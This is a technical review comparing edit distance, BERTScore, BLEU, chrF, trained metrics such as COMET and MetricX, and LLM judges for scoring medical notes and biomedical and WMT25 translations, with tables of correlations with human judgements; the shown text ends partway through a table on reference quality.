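### Levenshtein distance and BERTScore compared

Three texts could serve as the reference: the doctor's own note, the corrected draft, and the notes the evaluator took while listening. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings, with signs set so that higher is better.

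| Target | Reference | Levenshtein | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction time | doctor's own note | 0.547 | 0.497 |
| Correction time | corrected note | 0.780 | 0.688 |
| Correction time | evaluator's notes | 0.453 | 0.340 |
| Incorrect statements | average over all three | 0.566 | 0.530 |
| Omissions | average over all three | 0.531 | 0.645 |
| Omissions | maximum over all three | 0.697 | 0.676 |

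Levenshtein distance correlates more strongly with correction time than the embedding metrics do, with every reference. Its smallest lead, 0.05, could be chance, since a correlation of this size based on 285 notes has a standard error of about 0.04. The three leads are larger with Pearson correlations, ranging from 0.09 to 0.15.

BERTScore's lead over Levenshtein on omissions disappears when each note gets its maximum score over the three references instead of the average. It also disappears on Pearson correlations, where the averaged scores give 0.567 for Levenshtein and 0.558 for BERTScore. Even in the averaged Spearman results, where BERTScore beat Levenshtein, the best metric for omissions was BLEU, a fixed metric, at 0.685.

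Moramarco and colleagues also checked how well the length of a note predicts correction time. The number of sentences alone has a correlation of 0.413, which is stronger than for most of the metrics. With the doctor's own note as the reference, only Levenshtein, BERTScore and METEOR correlate more strongly, METEOR by just 0.002. With the evaluator's notes as the reference, only Levenshtein does.

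### Why edit distance fits correction time

Moramarco and colleagues suggest that their targets measure the work of turning a draft into an acceptable note, and that edit distance also measures work. One draft, for example, attributed diabetes to a patient's brother instead of the mother. Changing "brother" to "mother" takes two character edits, while adding a missing "No shortness of breath" takes 22. The addition takes longer to type, whichever error matters more to the patient. BERTScore averages the similarity of words, which is not directly related to typing.

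This account works well for correction time but less well for omissions. Moramarco and colleagues also apply it to the error counts, so edit distance should have ranked first on those counts under both ways of combining the references.

Length probably explains part of the lead. Edit distance is a count, so if a tenth of the characters need changing, a draft of 400 characters scores 40 and one of 800 scores 80. BERTScore would rate the two about equally, although the longer one takes more time to fix. Word error rate, which divides the number of word edits by the length of the reference, reached only 0.239 against the doctor's own note. But it also differs from Levenshtein distance in counting words rather than characters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A fairer comparison would have combined BERTScore with the length of the draft, which Moramarco and colleagues did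 not test.

BERTScore's limit on input length is an unlikely cause, because the notes from these mock consultations average just 161 tokens. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) warn in *ACI-BENCH* that metrics built on BERT can typically process only 512 tokens, too few for many full notes.

The highest correlation in the table, 0.780, is partly circular. The distance between the draft and the corrected note is roughly the amount of text the doctor deleted and typed, and the target is the time the same doctor spent doing so. The corrected note also exists only after the doctor has finished editing, when the editing time could be measured directly. Using it as the reference raises the correlations of other metrics too, because it keeps much of the draft's wording. BLEU's correlation is 0.382 with the doctor's own note as the reference and 0.642 with the corrected note. *Large Language Model Assistant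 for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found the same closeness in hospital notes, where physicians' edited versions of AI drafts had a ROUGE-L of 0.83 with the drafts and 0.69 with notes written by hand.

Using the doctor's own note as the reference causes a milder problem. That note is also one of the five candidates, so in a fifth of the comparisons a text is matched with itself and gets a perfect score. Since these notes were also quicker to correct, the self-matches probably raise every metric's correlation. Using the evaluator's notes as references avoids both problems, and Levenshtein then has its largest lead over BERTScore but its lowest correlation.

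*Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco et al., 2022), by members of the same team, used a different target. A doctor listed every fact in each of 20 real consultations, and three other doctors marked which of those facts a generated note contained and which of the note's statements were correct. The target was the average of the note's precision and recall, which measures the share of facts the note gets right rather than the effort of fixing it.

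| Metric | Reference: doctor's note | Reference: checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.003 | 0.284 |
| BERTScore | 0.375 | 0.580 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.493 | 0.553 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.431 | 0.636 |

Edit distance lost its advantage completely, and neither of its correlations was statistically significant. Twenty notes from a single model are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if Levenshtein's earlier success depended on measuring work. ROUGE-L still beat BERTScore with both references, so the failure did not extend to all fixed metrics.

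### Correction work as a measure of quality

Developers still use editing to measure note quality. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) divides the Levenshtein distance between the draft and the submitted note by the draft's length. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports a similar percentage and the editing time for discharge summaries.

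In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026) measure the share of a draft that survives the doctor's review. They report 97.99% over more than a million notes written with software from Knowtex, their employer. They write that this share must correlate with measured review time before it can be interpreted as saved effort, but they publish no review times. The measure also ignores additions. If a doctor keeps all 200 words of a draft and adds 100 missing ones, the share is still 100%. Yet omissions were the errors most closely tied to correction time in the mock consultations. Kang and Zhang have a separate measure of completeness, but they withhold it.

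Less editing doesn't necessarily mean a better note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising doctors often edited notes from an AI system and from human control groups, and saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances across all the groups. An independent panel then compared edited with unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that doctors mostly deleted, condensed and rephrased text, and that the amount of editing varied more between individuals than their specialties could explain. A formula that predicts correction time well may therefore reflect one doctor's preferences.

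### Trained metrics on medical notes

The mock consultation study included no trained metric. In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested 21 metrics on seven collections of medical text, but not edit distance. Their trained metrics included BLEURT and ClinicalBLEURT, their own version of BLEURT, which they trained further on 17,852 pairs of note sections and the error scores reviewers gave them.

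For three of the collections, annotators compared the facts in each generated text with those in the reference. The table combines each metric's correlations with factual F1, hallucinations and omissions, giving the F1 correlation double weight.

| Collection | Pairs | ROUGE-1 recall | BERTScore recall | BLEURT | ClinicalBLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short notes from dialogues | 400 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
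| Full consultation notes | 54 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Radiology summaries | 182 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

ROUGE-1 recall beats BLEURT on all three, but by at most 0.03, which is close to a tie. It was one of nine versions of ROUGE, and the choice of version matters a great deal, since ROUGE-1 precision scores 0.00 on the short notes. ClinicalBLEURT trails ROUGE-1 recall by much more, even though it was trained on medical text.

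ClinicalBLEURT did better at detecting hallucinations, a narrower task. Ben Abacha and colleagues split a larger collection of consultation notes into four sections. In three of them, ClinicalBLEURT's scores correlated more strongly with hallucinations than any other metric's, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.31. The best ROUGE version in each of those sections had a correlation between −0.18 and −0.25.

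The references in the consultation collection may also have favoured ROUGE. They began as drafts by summarisation models, which makes shared wording more likely, as with the corrected notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that metrics based on language models can outperform ROUGE when the references are free of this bias. Results on the short notes support this conclusion for BERTScore but not for BLEURT.

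### LLM judges

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with a jury of three language models that scored medical texts against a rubric. It measured agreement with clinicians by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect.

| Texts | LLM jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 consultation notes | 0.305 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.458 |
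| 25 answers to medical questions | 0.625 | 0.343 | 0.668 | 0.520 |
| Both | 0.474 | 0.361 | 0.441 | 0.426 |

Bedi and colleagues highlight the combined result, which favours the jury. On the notes alone, ROUGE-L agreed with the clinicians more closely than the jury did, and almost as closely as the clinicians agreed with one another. The sample is too small to establish that ROUGE-L is better than the jury on notes, because the 95% confidence intervals for all three automatic scorers run from 0 to at least 0.64.

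LLM judges have done well on related tasks with narrower questions. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a judge scored summaries of patient records with a validated questionnaire and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with experts. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with 600 for the experts. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a vote of ten models to decide whether particular facts appeared in a summary. The vote's agreement with the majority of seven physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician.

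Results vary more when a judge assesses several qualities. On therapy notes, *TN-Eval* (2025) found that an LLM judge was useful for completeness but agreed poorly with people on conciseness and faithfulness. N-gram metrics gave such similar scores that they were little help in judging quality. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites Williams and colleagues' comparison of five LLM judges, in which even the best judge matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

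In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) turned doctors' feedback on about 22,000 consultations into 25 yes-or-no questions for an LLM judge. In 109 pairs of notes, the notes that experts preferred scored significantly higher on this checklist, but not on one written without the feedback. Zhou and colleagues did not compare either checklist with a fixed metric.

*Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, by planting errors in 40 public reference notes. The authors work for Suki AI, which makes note-writing software. They used eleven kinds of error, such as an invented normal examination finding or a sentence moved to the wrong section, and built an LLM-based check for most of them. The median check found 95% of its errors, while ROUGE-1 never fell by more than 0.030 and BERTScore never fell by more than 0.023. Moving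 a sentence from the plan to the history left ROUGE-1 unchanged because it ignores word order. Edit distance, which they did not test, would count the moved text roughly twice, as a deletion and an insertion.

A metric can still be useful in such a test if its score drops only slightly, because the original note scores 1 against itself and any drop ranks the damaged copy lower. In practice, differences in wording between two good notes on the same consultation can lower the score much more, which would hide the error.

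The LLM judges did worse outside the test with planted defects. When Gupta and colleagues asked one judge only whether content was in the wrong section, it flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. On 1,446 notes from real use, the judges' overall measure of defects correlated with the doctors' ratings at only −0.15.

After clinicians had reviewed the 40 public reference notes, Gupta and colleagues counted at least one hallucination in 32 of them, and all 40 left out something that belonged in the note. A draft that avoided these mistakes would lose points on ROUGE, BERTScore or edit distance for departing from the reference.

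## Biomedical translation: trained metrics outside their training domain

BLEURT had no advantage over ROUGE on medical notes, possibly because it was trained on ratings of other kinds of text. Zouhar and colleagues tested this explanation for translation, where most trained metrics learn from WMT's yearly judgements, many of them on news. On biomedical abstracts, these metrics lost about two thirds of their average lead over fixed metrics, and BLEU overtook a few of them. The best version of COMET still beat every other metric.

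### The biomedical judgements

The texts were abstracts of research papers, which 21 systems had translated in 11 language directions for a 2021 WMT task. Linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 judgements using MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme in which they marked each error and gave it a category and a severity. The original references were of doubtful quality, because non-native speakers or translation software might have written them. Zouhar and colleagues therefore commissioned new references, which other annotators checked for errors and translators then corrected.

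| | WMT 2022 | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Segments without errors | 45% | 72% |
| Errors rated major or critical | 26% | 52% |
| Errors of fluency | 47% | 66% |
| Errors of accuracy | 44% | 18% |

Biomedical translations contained errors less often than WMT translations, but the errors were more serious, though most of the WMT annotation had no "critical" category. The vocabulary also differs, but not dramatically. Zouhar and colleagues measured the overlap between two genres as the share of the smaller vocabulary that also occurs in the larger. Biomedical text has an average overlap of 0.436 with the four WMT genres, the lowest average of any genre. But news and e-commerce have an overlap of only 0.349, less than either has with biomedical text.

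### How much of the lead disappeared

A metric's correlation with human scores depends partly on the translations in the test, so a lower correlation on biomedical text does not prove that the metric got worse. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each trained metric's gain in correlation over the average for three fixed metrics, BLEU, chrF and TER (a form of edit distance). They assumed that a change of domain does not make fixed metrics better or worse. The table gives segment-level Kendall correlations from their appendix, and the gains follow by subtraction.

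| Metric | WMT | Biomedical | Gain, WMT | Gain, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.134 | 0.213 | | |
| chrF | 0.151 | 0.192 | | |
| TER | 0.140 | 0.100 | | |
| *Average of the three* | 0.142 | 0.168 | | |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | +0.074 | +0.059 |
| Prism, with reference | 0.216 | 0.242 | +0.074 | +0.074 |
| Prism, with source only | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | +0.099 |
| COMET 2021, ratings | 0.309 | 0.284 | +0.167 | +0.116 |
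| COMET 2021, ratings and MQM | 0.328 | 0.249 | +0.186 | +0.081 |
| COMET 2022, ratings | 0.304 | 0.269 | +0.162 | +0.101 |
| COMET-QE 2021, no reference | 0.294 | 0.205 | +0.152 | +0.037 |
| COMETinho 2021, a compact COMET | 0.255 | 0.182 | +0.113 | +0.014 |
| UniTE | 0.301 | 0.249 | +0.159 | +0.081 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | +0.072 | −0.068 |
| GEMBA, an LLM judge | 0.280 | 0.159 | +0.138 | −0.009 |
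| GEMBA, no reference | 0.222 | 0.173 | +0.080 | +0.005 |

Prism uses a translation model to estimate how probable the output is, given the reference or the source. Like BERTScore, it was not trained on quality judgements, and neither metric shows the large losses of the trained ones. The average gain of the seven trained metrics (the COMET versions, UniTE and BLEURT) falls from 0.145 on WMT to 0.051 on biomedical text. BLEURT's gain becomes negative, as does that of GEMBA with a reference.

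BLEU beats BLEURT, COMETinho, COMET-QE and both versions of GEMBA on biomedical text. The wins over BLEURT and COMETinho are the most informative, because those two metrics also use the reference. COMET-QE does not, so BLEU had more information than it did. The best COMET is still well ahead of BLEU, at 0.284 to 0.213, and Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is the best metric on this text in absolute terms.

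The size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline. BLEU and chrF improved on biomedical text while TER got worse, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that domain doesn't affect formulas. The trained metrics' average lead over BLEU falls from 0.152 to 0.007, while their average lead over TER falls only from 0.146 to 0.120. The comparison with BERTScore avoids this problem and still shows a loss, from a lead of 0.070 to a deficit of 0.007.

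Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, reanalysed two of the language directions with a stricter measure that compares only translations of the same source sentence and gives credit for recognising ties, which are common when most translations contain no errors. For English into Russian, BLEU beat a rule that declares every pair a tie by nearly 20 percentage points, whereas on WMT data it barely beat that rule. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that BLEU benefits from literal, formulaic biomedical text, as it seems to on chest X-ray reports. For Chinese into English, no metric consistently beat the tie rule. When they averaged scores over small groups of segments to reduce noise, most metrics did better than chance and BLEU trailed the neural ones. Judging by the Russian result, the neural metrics probably lost part of their lead because BLEU did better on biomedical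 text.

### Locating the cause

COMET is trained in two stages, first on overall ratings and then on MQM annotations. Zouhar and colleagues retrained it for three language directions using only WMT data, with zero to eight passes over each kind.

| Training on WMT judgements | Correlation, WMT | Correlation, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| One pass over ratings | 0.324 | 0.282 |
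| One pass over ratings, one over MQM | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| One pass over ratings, eight over MQM | 0.323 | 0.270 |

COMET's biomedical correlation quadrupled after one pass over the WMT data, so most of what it learned there carried over, but the gap never closed. The correlation did not drop sharply later in training, as it would have if COMET had started as a good biomedical metric and then become too specialised. Stopping the training sooner would therefore not solve the problem.

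Adding biomedical judgements helped much more. Averaged over eight training runs, the correlation rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 judgements and to 0.328 with 6,000. COMET's design can therefore work for biomedical text if it is trained on suitable examples. Some of this improvement may have little to do with medicine, though. The added judgements concern the same translation systems as the test and probably come from the same annotators, so COMET could also have learned patterns specific to those systems and annotators.

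A remedy that needs fewer resources is to give the metric a few rated examples when it scores a translation. In *COMET-poly*, Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) built a version of COMET that retrieves human-rated translations of similar sentences and takes them as input along with the new translation. In preliminary tests on a new domain, it was only slightly better than their ordinary COMET.

COMET's weakness on biomedical text seems to come from its training on human judgements rather than from its underlying language model, XLM-RoBERTa, which had been trained on little medical text. BERTScore uses the same model, so Zouhar and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa further on text from each domain and rebuilt both metrics. As the model became better at predicting the text, BERTScore improved and COMET did not. Prism also improved with better translation models.

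Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) provide a cleaner test of that training in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*. They compared Prism with a version that differed only in being further trained on human judgements of news translations. Averaged over three language directions, this training raised the correlation with human scores by 0.033 on news and by 0.018 on TED talks, which the new version had not seen in training. The benefit shrank by almost half outside the training domain but remained positive. TED talks are probably closer to news than medical abstracts are.

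### When the references are machine translations

The same experiments also showed an advantage of trained metrics. Vamvas and colleagues replaced the human references with machine translations in which annotators had found no errors, taken from systems that were not being compared. These references are correct but tend to be more literal. For example, one human translator used the German for "outdoors", while the machine translation had a word-for-word rendering of "in fresh air". The table gives segment-level Kendall correlations, averaged over three language directions.

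| Metric | News, human reference | News, machine reference | TED, human reference | TED, machine reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.135 | 0.097 |
| chrF | 0.157 | 0.126 | 0.149 | 0.099 |
| Prism | 0.218 | 0.208 | 0.212 | 0.170 |
| Prism, trained on judgements | 0.251 | 0.245 | 0.229 | 0.217 |
| COMET | 0.283 | 0.274 | 0.246 | 0.228 |

On TED talks, BLEU lost 28% of its correlation with human judgements and chrF lost 33%, while COMET lost 7%. Training Prism on human judgements cut its loss from 20% to 5%. Literal references share many common phrases with any machine translation, so word overlap is a weaker measure of quality.

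On news, BLEU outperformed COMET only with human references. It ordered 73.8% of pairs of translation systems as the annotators did, compared with 69.3% for COMET. With machine references, BLEU dropped to 64.7% and COMET to 68.5%. Neither lead is firm, because accuracy on pairs of systems is a noisy measure.

BLEU's good results on the biomedical abstracts may therefore be partly due to the new, carefully checked references. Few users have such references. In commercial translation, the reference is often a machine translation that a person has corrected. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, warn that these corrected translations favour the system that produced the first draft.

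### Newer metrics on unfamiliar text

Trained metrics have changed since Zouhar and colleagues' experiments, but they are still less reliable on unfamiliar text. In a more controlled test, Schmidt and colleagues had the same annotators judge the same systems' translations of three kinds of English text: news, documents from the European Medicines Agency, and log entries by shift workers in chemical and pharmaceutical plants. The target languages were German, Korean and Chinese. The metrics included xCOMET, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, all trained on human judgements and used without reference translations.

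These metrics did no worse on the plant logs than on news when compared with one annotator at a time, but single annotators are inconsistent, which can hide a metric's mistakes. For English into German, Schmidt and colleagues averaged the scores of four annotators, which raised the metrics' agreement with people from 0.54 to 0.60 on news but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on the medicines documents. Agreement among the people rose by about 0.10 on both. Averaging the scores of four metrics brought no such improvement, so the metrics seem to make the same mistakes.

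The gap was wider for whole systems. On the plant logs, annotators' agreement on the ranking of systems was at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect, while the metrics mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.87. xCOMET apparently marks unusual language as wrong, which may explain the gap. It found 80% of the errors that annotators had marked in the logs, but only 23% of its own marks were correct. The main comparison included no fixed metric, so it shows a weakness of trained metrics but not that a fixed metric would do better.

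Hämmerl and colleagues found a more severe failure on commercial material such as manuals and interface text. They tested whether metrics scored a human editor's corrected version higher than the original machine translation. CometKiwi was barely better than guessing, and GEMBA, running on GPT-4.1, did worse. One simple cause is that CometKiwi doesn't detect non-breaking spaces, which French requires before some punctuation marks. It also gave 84.2 points to a German translation that invented a word for a blank to be filled in, but only 78.9 to one that correctly kept the blank.

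To address this, they trained CometKiwi on 10,000 segments whose target scores came mainly from chrF++, a fixed metric that compared each machine translation with its corrected version. They added 5,000 pairs of original and corrected translations so that CometKiwi would learn to prefer the corrected one. Training that included such pairs raised accuracy by 6.1 to 13.8 percentage points across the company's data and a public collection. On the company's data, training on the chrF++ scores alone made CometKiwi worse at choosing between two versions of a sentence, but better at ranking translations of different sentences.

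In tests on other unfamiliar texts, fixed metrics rarely clearly outperform trained ones. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics on the medical and philosophical Greek of the ancient physician Galen. BERTScore tracked expert scores best, and the sample was too small to show whether COMET tracked them better or worse than chrF++ and BLEU. COMET scores also failed to reveal some catastrophic mistranslations.

 
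For this reason, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* advises against relying on any automatic metric alone.

On social media posts, the problem extends beyond trained metrics. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) reports that translations with more severe errors scored 31% higher on xCOMET, 7% higher on CometKiwi and 9% higher on BERTScore. These errors usually come from translating slang or cultural references literally, which keeps the output close to the source. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) found the same bias toward literal wording for translations of Russian memes, where three leading reference-free metrics tended to rank translation methods in the opposite order from a human evaluator.

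Fixed metrics can share this bias through their references. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), giving machine translation systems instructions about audience and purpose raised their translations' ratings from an LLM judge but lowered their xCOMET and chrF++ scores. The judge and xCOMET disagreed most on informal text, for which the references were rather formal. chrF ranked above trained metrics in the 2025 WMT competition, but it cannot correct for a reference in the wrong style.

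## The 2025 translation metrics competition: chrF above trained metrics

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 scorers across 16 language pairs. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the first three places for scoring single passages, ahead of every trained metric and LLM judge. Three years earlier, the report on WMT's metrics competition was subtitled "Stop Using BLEU" because neural metrics had agreed with human judges better than word-matching formulas did.

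Of the three, only chrF is a fixed metric. YiSi-1 is a frozen-embedding metric like BERTScore, but it gives rare words more weight. The lead over the best trained metric is small and depends on two of the languages, Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri.

### Overall results

The texts were passages of several sentences from news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts. About 20 systems translated them for each language pair. For 14 pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking the errors in each translation and then scoring it from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect). The other two pairs, English into Korean and Japanese into Chinese, had MQM scores, which are calculated from the number and severity of the errors.

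Professional translators wrote references for 14 of the pairs. English into Italian and English into Maasai had none, so chrF could not be used for them. The table gives averages over the other 14 pairs.

| Scorer | Type | Uses reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | frozen embeddings | yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | fixed | yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | frozen embeddings | yes | 0.553 | 0.770 |
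| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | fixed | yes | 0.551 | 0.784 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3) | LLM judge | yes | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| BLEU | fixed | yes | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | trained | yes | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| COMET-22 | trained | yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | LLM judge | no | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| MetricX-25, main entry | trained | no | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| TASER-No-Ref | LLM judge | no | 0.499 | 0.833 |
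| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | no | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| CometKiwi | trained | no | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | no | 0.352 | 0.833 |

At segment level, chrF leads the best trained metric by only 0.015. At system level, it leads COMET-22 by 0.080, although GPT-4.1 beats both. Part of COMET-22's deficit comes from translation systems whose developers had probably optimised them for metrics like it. When Lavie and colleagues excluded those systems, COMET-22 rose to 0.770, close to chrF's 0.786.

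### How the two measures work

The segment-level measure compares only translations of the same source passage. A scorer gets a pair right if it ranks the two translations the same way as the human annotator, ties included. Metrics such as chrF almost never give two translations the same score, so the measure uses *tie calibration*, which counts score differences below a cut-off as ties and chooses the cut-off that gives the metric its highest accuracy.

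Suppose an annotator gives translations A, B, C and D the scores 90, 90, 60 and 20, and a metric gives them 62, 60, 55 and 57.

| Pair | Human preference | Metric's difference | No cut-off | Cut-off of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | tie | 2 | wrong | right |
| A and C | A | 7 | right | right |
| A and D | A | 5 | right | right |
| B and C | B | 5 | right | right |
| B and D | B | 3 | right | right |
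| C and D | C | −2 | wrong | wrong |

Calibration raises the metric's accuracy from 4/6 to 5/6. A cut-off of 3 points would wrongly count B and D as a tie and lower the accuracy to 4/6 again.

Calibration can create ties but not break them. If an LLM judge gives the four translations 90, 90, 90 and 50, no cut-off can separate C from A and B. The measure also has a floor equal to the share of pairs that the annotators tied, because a scorer can always do at least that well by calling every pair a tie.

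The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, asks how confidently the scorer and the annotators separate two translation systems. For each pair of systems i and j, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value for system i being better, and the same test on the metric's scores gives another. The measure is

$$\text{SPA}=1-\underset{i<j}{\text{mean}}\,\big|p^{\text{human}}_{ij}-p^{\text{metric}}_{ij}\big|.$$

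If the two p-values are 0.02 and 0.30, the metric gets 0.72 for that pair. Lavie and colleagues suspected this fairly new measure might have caused the surprising ranking, so they repeated the comparison with plain pairwise accuracy, which ignores how certain a difference is. The scores hardly changed, with chrF at 0.783, COMET-22 at 0.701 and GPT-4.1 at 0.849.

Small chrF differences are still not trustworthy despite these scores. A difference of 0.66 points between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on chrF, but the difference must reach 2.8 points for an 80% chance that the human scores also differ significantly.

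### Results by language

The next table gives segment-level scores for each language pair, starting with those where chrF leads MetricX-25-Ref by the most. The last two rows are averages.

| Language pair | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | MetricX-25-Ref | TASER-Ref | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 0.625 | 0.628 | 0.472 | 0.370 | 0.432 | 0.531 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.611 | 0.560 | 0.651 | 0.563 |
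| English–Icelandic | 0.730 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.702 | 0.736 | 0.660 |
| English–Japanese | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.494 | 0.454 |
| English–Korean | 0.465 | 0.466 | 0.474 | 0.458 | 0.499 | 0.503 |
| English–Serbian | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.588 | 0.594 | 0.506 |
| Czech–German | 0.556 | 0.540 | 0.536 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.464 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.487 | 0.482 | 0.465 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.464 |
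| English–Czech | 0.550 | 0.539 | 0.552 | 0.558 | 0.557 | 0.469 |
| English–Estonian | 0.591 | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.610 | 0.522 |
| English–Ukrainian | 0.520 | 0.515 | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.434 |
| English–Chinese | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.496 | 0.513 | 0.484 | 0.415 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 0.490 | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.535 | 0.512 | 0.404 |
| English–Russian | 0.492 | 0.489 | 0.514 | 0.556 | 0.536 | 0.458 |
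| *All 14 pairs* | 0.554 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.549 | 0.489 |
| *Without Arabic and Bhojpuri* | 0.540 | 0.528 | 0.538 | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.479 |

Although chrF has the higher average, it beats MetricX-25-Ref in only six of the 14 pairs. Without Egyptian Arabic, MetricX-25-Ref leads by 0.552 to 0.549. Without Bhojpuri as well, MetricX-25-Ref leads by 0.011, chrF is level with COMET-22, and BLEU falls below both trained metrics.

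A second set of human ratings, covering 12 of these pairs, supports the same conclusion. chrF averages 0.568 over all 12, ahead of COMET-22 at 0.552 and MetricX-25-Ref at 0.551. Without Arabic and Bhojpuri, MetricX-25-Ref leads at 0.570, followed by COMET-22 at 0.556 and chrF at 0.555.

The 2025 result is therefore a large reversal in two languages. Results are mixed in the other twelve, where COMET-22 has no real lead over chrF.

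### Translations in the wrong language

Some translation systems did not write in the requested language. For Egyptian Arabic, they often produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. For Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, they produced a mixture of languages.

Annotators marked this down heavily. Lavie and colleagues call a translation catastrophic if it scores below 10 points, and they tested how well each scorer detected such translations. Many scorers got an F1 of exactly 76% on Arabic. A scorer that flags every translation would get this result if about 61% of them were catastrophic. If annotators gave all the catastrophic translations a zero, about 37% of pairs would be ties (0.61 × 0.61), which matches the segment-level score of 0.369 or 0.370 that some 30 scorers share on Arabic. MetricX-25-Ref is among them, so its segment scores were no more useful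 than calling every pair a tie. Its system-level score was 0.322, so it tended to rank the translation systems in the wrong order.

Fixed metrics detect this kind of failure well if the reference is in the right dialect. When a system outputs Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, the output shares fewer words and character sequences with an Egyptian reference than a correct translation would, so chrF and BLEU score it lower. A trained metric probably scores the same text as a fluent and accurate translation.

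Access to the reference translation does not by itself explain the difference, since MetricX-25-Ref and COMET-22 also had it. The underlying language model does not explain it either, since BERTScore and COMET-22 both use XLM-RoBERTa, but BERTScore has the highest score on Arabic, 0.672, and COMET-22 has 0.472. COMET-22 may be less sensitive to dialect because it compares whole passages instead of single tokens, or because it was trained on human ratings.

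The choice of translation systems probably widened the gap. The organisers used automatic metrics to decide which systems' output people would rate, and these metrics did not flag the systems that wrote in the wrong language or dialect. As a result, the test contained many errors that a trained metric with the same weakness could not detect.

chrF is also unreliable at detecting catastrophic translations in general. On Bhojpuri, its F1 for finding them was 36%, compared with 61% for Claude 4 and 78% for the second human annotator. On Serbian, where some systems used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, its F1 was only 17%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for the human. The Serbian result is odd because a Latin-script text shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference, so chrF should detect it easily. Perhaps annotators accepted some of the Latin-script translations, which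 would make chrF's low scores for them false alarms.

### How much the references helped

All the scorers in the first eight segment-level rank groups appear to have used references. GEMBA-v2, in the ninth group, was the best scorer that did not. Many recent trained metrics were entered without references, so they ranked below chrF partly because they had less information. MetricX-25 scored 0.539 in its version with references and 0.524 in the version designed to work without them, so the reference accounts for about half of chrF's lead over the reference-free version.

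Lavie and colleagues tested what happens when reference translations are poor. In five language pairs, annotators rated the reference above every translation system. In three others, it ranked around tenth, below many of the machine translations. The table compares system-level scores in the two groups.

| Language pair | Reference | chrF | COMET-22 | MetricX-25-Ref | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
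| English–Egyptian Arabic | good | 0.847 | 0.674 | 0.322 | 0.868 |
| English–Estonian | good | 0.846 | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.840 |
| English–Icelandic | good | 0.893 | 0.883 | 0.866 | 0.929 |
| English–Japanese | good | 0.813 | 0.462 | 0.559 | 0.761 |
| Japanese–Chinese | good | 0.857 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.940 |
| English–Russian | poor | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.686 | 0.816 |
| English–Chinese | poor | 0.658 | 0.652 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
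| Czech–German | poor | 0.896 | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.899 |

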